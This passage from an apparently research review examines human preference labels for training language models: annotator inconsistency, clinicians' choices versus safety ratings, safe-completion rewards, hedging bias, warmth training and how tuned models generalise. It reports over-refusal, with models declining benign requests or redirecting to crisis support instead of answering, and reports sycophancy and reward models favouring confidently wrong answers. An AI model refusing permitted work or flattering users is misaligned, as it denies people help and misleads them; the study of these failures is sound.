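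An annotator may form a preference only when asked, and such constructed preferences depend on what comes to mind at that moment. Someone who has just read about a bankruptcy may choose the cautious answer, but might have chosen the encouraging one a day earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these labels contain some information. Someone who picks the cautious answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a developer can defend training on that preference.

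Annotators may also understand the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Someone who reads it as "supportive" may choose the encouraging answer, while someone who reads it as "informative" prefers the one with more detail on the savings problem. Both would choose the same way next month, so repeating the question would not reveal that they read the word differently. Clearer instructions might remove this disagreement, whereas personalising the assistant would build the misunderstanding into it.

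### Evidence from repeated and reworded ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. In one, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of these involved the same answer to the same prompt, and it is not inconsistent to give different answers different scores.

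The researchers narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and chatbot stayed the same, and judged the cause of each. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive.

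These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are, because every case was chosen for its inconsistency. The researchers also inferred what annotators were thinking from the content they rated, much as Zhang and colleagues did. PRISM's ratings apply to whole conversations, so the same exchange could have deserved different scores at different points.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

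One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might reasonably disagree with those judgments. "Maximize reactor power output" sounds more like running a power station than "rapidly increase reactivity" does. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's ratings shifted considerably more than language models' did when rewording changed a scenario's meaning. Reacting to wording can therefore be a sign of careful reading. The survey of 15 people in the original prompt study adds little evidence, since only one of its two pairs showed a statistically significant shift.

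Rating scales may also exaggerate instability, because people have to choose a number as well as make a judgement. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that people agreed more with each other in aesthetic judgements when they compared items in pairs than when they scored them. When scoring, some people used the ends of the scale 10% of the time and others 81%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about comparisons. Ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 repeats (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first rated their choice "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better". Two people with identical views who were this inconsistent would disagree with each other about a third of the time. The roughly 73% agreement among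 OpenAI's contractors could therefore arise without any lasting differences between them, although their task was different and ten people are too few to be sure.

Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between people was only modest, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People therefore have lasting differences, at least in how similar they judge two texts to be.

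### What filtering out inconsistent annotators changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms shifts mean harm ratings by 13.2 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures need careful interpretation.

They did not measure inconsistency here by repeating any question. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

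inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings

where each random set has as many ratings as the theme. The prompts within a theme are different, and some are much worse than others. One self-injury prompt asks which household items are dangerous in order to avoid them, and another leaves that purpose out. An annotator who gives the first 20 and the second 80 gets a higher ratio, other things equal, than one who gives both 80, but may simply have read more carefully.

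The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgements make the data more permissive. But people who distinguish between prompts within a theme will also tend to rate fewer of them as very harmful. Even on the researchers' reading, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, if the two halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts.

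Ghafouri and colleagues counted flipped verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and checking whether the majority judged its harm to be above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% figure covers only the 17 prompts, there were about 91 prompts in total. If it covers both counts, there were about 150, and removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would presumably flip some close verdicts too. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

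### Indifference between acceptable answers

Annotators may also choose inconsistently because they find both answers acceptable, which is different from having no opinion. This possibility matters especially for tone. Someone may read both answers to the job question carefully, decide that either would be fine, and choose differently next time.

Ghafouri and colleagues' formal model has no separate category for indifference. An annotator prefers the first answer, prefers the second, or has no genuine preference, and the last group combines indifference with inattention and having no opinion. The researchers advise excluding that group's labels or giving them less weight. This is reasonable when training a reward model to pick winners, but it discards useful evidence if the developer wants to know which answers are acceptable. If careful people can't choose between two answers, both are probably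 safe to give, whereas two answers that nobody read properly might both be bad.

Indifference could explain many of the changed "slightly better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, since a person who sees little difference has little reason to choose the same way twice. It explains the ratings less well, because someone who thinks a greeting is fine has no obvious reason to score it 10.

### Designs that could separate the causes

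Saravanan and colleagues showed that repeated labels and an option to abstain can separate noise, firm disagreement and the absence of a preference. An abstain button still combines several answers, so it would help to offer "both are fine", "both are bad" and "it depends on facts I don't have" as separate options. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators in the sentence-judging task mentioned earlier chose just one label 83% of the time, even though they were allowed to choose more. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between people, not from individuals who were unsure.

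It also helps to ask annotators how the answers differ, as well as which one they prefer. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people chose the better answer in each of 23 pairs, then compared the answers on specific attributes. If two annotators agree that one answer is more cautious but disagree about which is better, they want different things. If they disagree about which is more cautious, they may be reading the answers differently.

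Firm differences still have to be divided into taste, missing context and conflicts of value. Changing the prompt or the question could help, and the table shows what one would expect for the job question:

| Test | Noise | Taste | Missing context | Conflict of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair a week later, in reverse order | Choices often change | Choices stay the same | Choices stay the same if people assume the same facts | Choices stay the same |
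| Add that a partner's salary covers the rent | Disagreement remains | Disagreement remains | Disagreement shrinks | Disagreement remains |
| Ask whether other users could receive the rejected answer | No clear pattern | Usually yes | Yes, if their circumstances differ | Often no |

The last test relies on people rarely objecting when others get a style they dislike themselves. Someone who finds chatty answers grating can accept that other users enjoy them, but an annotator who believes an adviser must protect people from ruin may object to anyone receiving the encouraging answer. The distinctions won't always be clear, because a new fact can also change which values are at stake. If a partner pays the rent, less protection is needed, and the protective annotator may also prefer the encouraging answer.

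For a simple check of consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. To estimate one person's consistency, they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats. For a more thorough check, they suggest repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria, which adds at least half to the cost.

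Adding annotators makes average ratings more reliable. For ratings of audio, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that a moderately reliable average requires three or four people per item, and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rating. Larger groups, such as those behind the 25 annotations per example in the Infinity-Chat dataset (covered in a later section), show much more clearly how opinion divides, but not how stable each person's choice is.

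## Experiments on caution and tone

Most experiments on caution and tone test whether the favoured answers are safe or true. An answer that misleads a patient is wrong whatever anyone prefers, but the cautious and encouraging answers to the job question are both acceptable. Only experiments that compare two acceptable answers directly test whether comparisons can teach a model which one to give. Few experiments were designed this way, though several include some such comparisons.

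### Clinicians' choices and their safety ratings

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, compared clinicians' preferences with the same clinicians' safety ratings. The data came from MOOVE, an online platform where more than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries had assessed answers from 13 language models. The prompts ranged from short questions about guidelines to descriptions of patients. Clinicians saw two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picked the better one. They also rated answers on several criteria from −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading) to +2 (strong). Of the 26,804 comparisons collected, 5,168 had all the data needed to compare a clinician's choice with that clinician's ratings.

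| Criterion | Chosen answer rated worse | Rated the same | Rated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Managing uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the sum of the first two columns. Depending on the criterion, 39.0% to 46.0% of votes went to an answer that the clinician had rated no better than the other. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

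But the 46.0% counts ties as "no better", including votes where both answers were perfectly safe and there was no safer one to choose. The individual votes followed the clinicians' own safety ratings fairly closely. When clinicians rated one answer as more harmless than the other, they chose it about 93% of the time, and when they rated one as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because someone who has just picked an answer may rate it generously on everything.

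The ties are more relevant to tone, because a clinician who rated two answers equally harmless and accurate must have chosen between them on other grounds. The choice was between acceptable answers only if both were rated well, and the published rates combine these ties with those in which both answers were rated badly.

To find out what drove the votes, the researchers tried to predict them from different sets of features. Harmlessness and accuracy ratings gave a fit of 0.551, where 0 means no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. Elhassan and colleagues infer that presentation explains slightly more than safety. But the two sets overlap so much that the small difference in fit means little. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is less safe.

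Whether an answer refused or escalated the case had almost no predictive value (0.0002). Few answers did either, so this result doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to caution.

The paper's comparison of whole models is weaker evidence. The most preferred model received failing harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for what the researchers call a more conservative model. But the more conservative model was the second most preferred, and the models did not all answer the same questions.

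### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

A developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking about helpfulness and safety separately, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022. Someone then has to decide how the two kinds of label combine. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

combined score = helpfulness + w × safety

Suppose the encouraging answer to the job question scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and the cautious answer scores 2 for each. The encouraging answer wins if w, the weight on safety relative to helpfulness, is below 1, and the cautious one wins if w is above 1. Even if the annotators agree on all four scores, whoever sets w decides which answer wins. A developer who trains one reward model on both helpfulness and safety pairs also sets a weight, perhaps without noticing, through the number of each.

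Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, replaces the fixed weight with a limit. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, it treats safety as a cost with a Lagrangian constraint. In general, such a constraint means that training maximises

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost − limit)

and raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. The developer chooses the limit, and training finds the weight. This works well for dangerous content, where a developer can say how much is too much. It does nothing to separate two answers that cost the same. If both answers to the job question count as harmless, their costs are equal and helpfulness alone decides between them.

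### Partial help in place of refusal

Separate scores also let developers reward answers between full compliance and refusal. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI explain that the company wanted this because it had trained its model o3 to either comply with a request or refuse it. When asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, o3 gave full specifications, but it refused when the same request began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

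For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can come from doing the task or from offering useful alternatives. A detailed answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.2 would earn 0.18, and a bare refusal with helpfulness 0.1 and safety 1 would earn 0.1. A general answer with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1 would earn 0.6, so the model learns to give that one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

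OpenAI ran two comparisons. The first used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training. A reasoning model graded the answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the first comparison, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe as the other version on plainly benign and plainly malicious prompts, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a response with concrete alternatives 3.

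OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing the company's policy. Three to five people assessed each comparison.

| Outside reviewers' judgement | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

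Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which answer best balanced helpfulness and safety. That question is more relevant than the safety ratings to choices between acceptable answers, because when both answers were safe, reviewers were judging how much help to give and how to decline the rest. The evidence is fairly good that people prefer partial help to a bare refusal, although OpenAI was testing its own method.

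The method gives no guidance on the job question. Both answers would presumably get a safety score of 1, so the reward would equal the helpfulness score. OpenAI's definition of helpfulness includes support for the user's "underlying well-being and goals", and a grader could cite that phrase in favour of either answer.

### When a refusal counts as a mistake

Over-refusal means declining a request that a model should have answered, so measuring it requires a way to identify such requests. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, identified these requests by their source. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with several methods, including RLHF and DPO, and calculated a false rejection rate only on datasets of ordinary, non-harmful instructions. An LLM judge decided whether the model had withheld an answer. They then combined this rate with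 two measures of harmful output into one safety score, on which RLHF and DPO did best. A combined score can hide over-refusal, because a reduction in harmful output can offset needless refusals.

Ordinary instructions are also an easy test, since few of them look dangerous. Harder tests use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI included some of these in its set of 620 biology prompts to check for over-refusal. In OpenAI's larger evaluation, a model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this classifier is conservative, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Counting mistaken refusals only among the benign prompts would therefore miss some that other people consider unreasonable.

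All these definitions suit prompts where refusing is clearly wrong, but they cannot settle whether a model should refuse when annotators disagree. They also miss excessive caution in answers that do not refuse. A model could answer the job question with five paragraphs of warnings and still have a false rejection rate of zero. Janiak and colleagues separately measured whether answers contained unnecessary material, which might catch this. However, their judge agreed with people only 63.2% of the time on conciseness, compared with 98.4% on safety.

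A user's tone can also trigger misplaced caution. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of medical questions fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. Mentioning crisis support alongside a correct answer might have been kind.

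### Penalties on hedging

Most evidence on expressions of uncertainty comes from reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with versions containing strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", or weakeners, such as "I think". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and those with strengtheners 0.82. Statements with weakeners received negative scores, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). *Relying on the Unreliable* also found that human preference labels were biased against weakeners but not in favour of strengtheners. People may therefore dislike hedging without wanting extra confidence, but the labels alone can't establish this, because hedged answers may lose for other reasons, such as being vague.

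In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of hedging. They took answers to questions with known solutions and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of them, changing nothing else. They tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

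The drop in accuracy is clearly a failure, not a choice among acceptable answers, because the reward model gives a false answer the higher score for sounding sure. Choosing between a correct answer and a hedged version of it is closer to a choice among acceptable answers, since both are true, but Fein and colleagues reasonably regard the direct version as better if the model can reliably give the correct answer.

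The job question is different because nobody knows whether the business will succeed. "I'm not sure this will work" is accurate, and penalising it would push the model towards false confidence as well as a brisker tone. Fein and colleagues tested only questions with verifiable answers, so it remains untested whether reward models penalise hedging as much on open questions.

People do not always penalise hedging, and OpenAI's instructions to its contractors may even have led them to reward it. The clinicians on MOOVE chose the answer they rated better at managing uncertainty far more often than the one they rated worse (54.7% against 4.0%). How judges treat hedging probably depends a great deal on their instructions and expertise.

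Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty without new labels. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before computing a score. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

new h = h − (p · h) p

After this change, the models tended to score hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong and direct answers higher on questions they had got right. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. A reward model can therefore lose much of its bias against hedging and still judge quality about as well.

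The same technique failed for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a change of tone alone affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed it to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten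 replies.

The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests:

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages. The rise was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

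Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the data. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so they attribute the damage in the warm-trained models to warmth. They acknowledge that cold and warm replies may also differ in other ways.

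Shi and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They argue that the right control is the original replies, with no change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters. Averaging their published scores over the three models gives these changes in accuracy:

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
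| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the original replies harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause was the difference between the training conversations and the test questions, not warmth.

The two results are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Shi and colleagues used small models and almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and both choices could make fine-tuning itself more harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models. Warmth may well have caused the errors in the larger models, and fine-tuning itself most of those in the small ones. Testing larger models on the original replies would help settle this.

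Some of the reply's own results also count against warmth. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task, using a direct tone for mathematics, for instance, and a firm one for prompts that invite flattery. General accuracy mostly held up in both. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uniformly warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points, and all three scored higher when trained on the varied tones. On the first dataset, though, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies, so the effect of warmth on honesty seems to depend heavily on the data.

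Both teams relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, so none of these models learned warmth from preference pairs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that annotators may reward warmth over correctness, but did not test this. In one preliminary run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse.

The outcomes were also losses of accuracy or honesty, so they don't show whether a model can learn when warmth suits a user. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily in personal advice, which is closer to the job question but still concerns mistakes. A direct test would tune a model on pairs of answers that differ only in warmth. People could probably recognise the difference, since raters in a study by Shi and colleagues used the empathy scale very differently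 but generally agreed on which answer to a question was more empathetic. People might still disagree about which answer they would rather receive.

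## Experiments on generalisation beyond the training pairs

A developer can't collect comparisons for every question users will ask. There might be 500 pairs about leaving a job and none about moving abroad or having optional surgery, so what a model learns from the 500 has to carry over to the other questions. This can fail in several ways. The reward model may rank answers wrongly on the new prompts. Even if it ranks them well, the tuned model may not write better ones. And if the tuned model does become more cautious on new prompts, it may have learned only to open every reply with a warning rather than to match its caution to the danger.

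*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three things that can change after training: the mix of people whose preferences count, the prompts, and what people choose when the prompt and answers stay the same. An experiment that changes all three at once can show that a model fails, but not which change caused the failure.

### Reward models on new prompts

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested transfer on a large scale using votes from public forums. They paired two answers to the same post and counted the one with more net upvotes as preferred, so they needed no annotators. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and separately on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table shows how often each version picked the right answer on three tests, where guessing would score 50%:

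| Training data | Chatbot Arena visitors' choices | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |

The version trained only on mathematics predicted people's choices between chatbot answers as well as the one trained on all of StackExchange. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer across domains. Something clearly transfers, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures what it is. Voters on a mathematics forum and visitors to Chatbot Arena may both reward clear reasoning, or they may both favour longer answers.

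For the main experiment, they trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked the loss on three kinds of test:

- Adversarial tests require a model to spot answers that contain planted errors, miss the point or leave things out. The loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- Objective tests compare correct and incorrect answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. With more data, the largest model improved on all of them, the middle one on some and the smallest on none.
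- Subjective tests use the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off or even rose, at every model size.

The flat results on subjective tests matter most for tone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tests reward style. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the people and GPT-4 still favoured longer or richer answers. To check this, they predicted each choice from the reward model's score, the answers' lengths and how many lists, headings and bold passages the answers contained. After this adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's choices. More training data still didn't help, which they call an open question.

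Style bias is an especially poor explanation for the HelpSteer2 results, because accounting for style barely changed them. The alternative is that people share fewer preferences on such prompts, so there is less for a model to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and the most common cause they identified was verbosity. If some annotators prefer long answers and others prefer short ones, their preferences cancel out on average, so accounting for length makes no difference even though individual choices remain hard to predict.

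Agreement between human raters gives a rough estimate of how much the model could still improve. After further training on about 800,000 ordinary preference pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted 68.9% of Chatbot Arena choices. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If Arena visitors agreed at that rate, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be right between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement was concentrated in evenly split pairs or spread across all pairs. That would leave some room for improvement, but Arena visitors follow no common instructions and probably agree less often than trained contractors.

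Style bias therefore seems a good explanation for why larger models looked no better, but a lack of shared preferences seems more likely to explain why extra data didn't help. Votes on technical answers may also contain little information about tone. Because HelpSteer2's individual labels are public, researchers could measure the trend separately on pairs where annotators agreed and pairs where they didn't. If extra data reduced the loss only where annotators agreed, a lack of shared preferences would be the likely cause. If it didn't reduce the loss on either group, the forum votes would be the more likely problem.

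Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, help explain why extra data might do so little. They consider two kinds of prompt that call for opposite answers, and suppose that a model's internal representations of each kind form a cluster. Someone then flips a fraction ε of the labels at random. They prove that the model still makes few errors on new prompts of the same kinds if, among other conditions,

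ε ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and γ is larger when the clusters are tighter. With γ = 2, the fraction (2 + γ)/γ is 2, and with γ = 0.2 it is 11. Tolerating the same share of flipped labels would then take roughly 30 times as many examples. Prompts that call for caution and prompts that call for encouragement may well lie close together in a model's representations, since both describe someone with a plan and some savings. The theorem treats every flipped label as an error, however, and no amount of data would settle a lasting disagreement between annotators.

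*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones. These models could do well on their training dataset and still fail on other preference datasets, apparently because training had drawn them towards features specific to that dataset.

### The reward inside a DPO model

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares an ordinary reward model with the implicit reward, which is the reward implied by a DPO-tuned model's probabilities. One test changed the prompts but kept the same human labellers. Both models were trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. Another test used prompts from the same dataset as in training, but with answers written by different models. The implicit reward was consistently less accurate in both tests. All of these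 results come from one small model with 2 billion parameters.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect DPO to be more fragile. It analyses a simplified case in which answers lie along a line, with the model's most probable answer at one point and the best answer at another. The answers that receive the most extreme weights in DPO's updates can then lie outside the stretch between these two points, sometimes far outside. As a result, training may concentrate on answers that are neither typical of the model nor good. Real answers vary in far more than one dimension, so this only suggests how the problem could arise.

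Tuned models can fail to rank even their own training pairs correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that both RLHF and DPO often fail to make models rank the preferred answer above the rejected one, and attributes this largely to the reference models. For example, if the preferred answer is cautious but the reference model gives an encouraging one a far higher probability, tuning can make the cautious answer much more likely and still leave it less likely than the encouraging one. The paper also reports that ranking accuracy does not always rise with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answers, so developers have to examine the answers a model writes to know how it behaves.

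### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Ranking errors become more serious when a developer searches hard for high-scoring answers. This is reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. Bai and colleagues saw early signs of it when the scores from their two independently trained reward models began to diverge.

A simple way to search is best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. The table shows what happens on average with N = 256, when quality has a standard deviation of 1:

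| Standard deviation of the error | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

If the reward model makes larger errors on new prompts, the score rises more and the answers improve less. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the answers were improving especially well in the new domain. In this simple model, true quality never falls because the errors are unrelated to it. Quality can fall if the reward model favours something harmful, such as false confidence, which Fein and colleagues found that reward models reward.

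In a recent experiment by Wang and colleagues, whether training on more votes improved the answers depended on the final judge. They used WorldPM to choose among 256 answers to each prompt and had LLM judges assess the chosen answers. With the 72-billion-parameter version, results on the Arena-Hard benchmark kept improving until the reward model had seen about 10 million pairs, but results on AlpacaEval peaked at only 0.6 million. The chosen answers became shorter as training went on. Arena-Hard's judge is explicitly told to value concision, while AlpacaEval's is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective. This was not over-optimisation in the usual sense, because the number of answers searched stayed the same.

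### Tuned models on new prompts

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined the answers that tuned models write. They tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on a source domain and then tested each on a target domain. They tested three shifts: from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence.

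The experiments compared supervised fine-tuning with five preference methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO uses answers individually labelled as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, while ORPO combines imitation of the chosen answer with a preference term and needs no reference model. PPO and GRPO are RLHF algorithms, so they train on the model's own new answers. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

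An LLM judge compared each model's summary with one written by a person. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won after training only on Reddit data. Supervised fine-tuning came before each preference method.

| Method | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Gap | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 4.1 |
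| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | −1.0 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 | 13.3 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 8.3 |

On Llama, DPO, PPO and GRPO all won between 58% and 60% of comparisons on news, well above the 36% after supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO's gap between Reddit and news was nearly ten times GRPO's, but it was large because DPO did so well on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise this gap and conclude that methods trained on fixed answers are very brittle and fail to transfer without adaptation to the target domain. For someone who wants good news summaries from Reddit preferences, though, the three methods worked about equally well on Llama, and most methods hardly worked at all on OLMo.

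These results partly agree with two earlier ones. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, from 2023, found that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning to new inputs, particularly those that differ more from the training data. It also found that RLHF makes outputs less varied. The same advantage in generalisation is clear for Llama but slight for OLMo. Rafailov and colleagues also tested Reddit-trained models on news, and DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries while PPO won 26%. In the newer experiment PPO was marginally ahead, so it remains unclear which method transfers better.

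Oddly, PPO made Llama's Reddit summaries worse (59.6% to 44.3%) but improved its news summaries. Over-optimisation could explain the decline on Reddit, but not obviously the improvement on news. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that PPO's known instability made the model lose some habits specific to Reddit.

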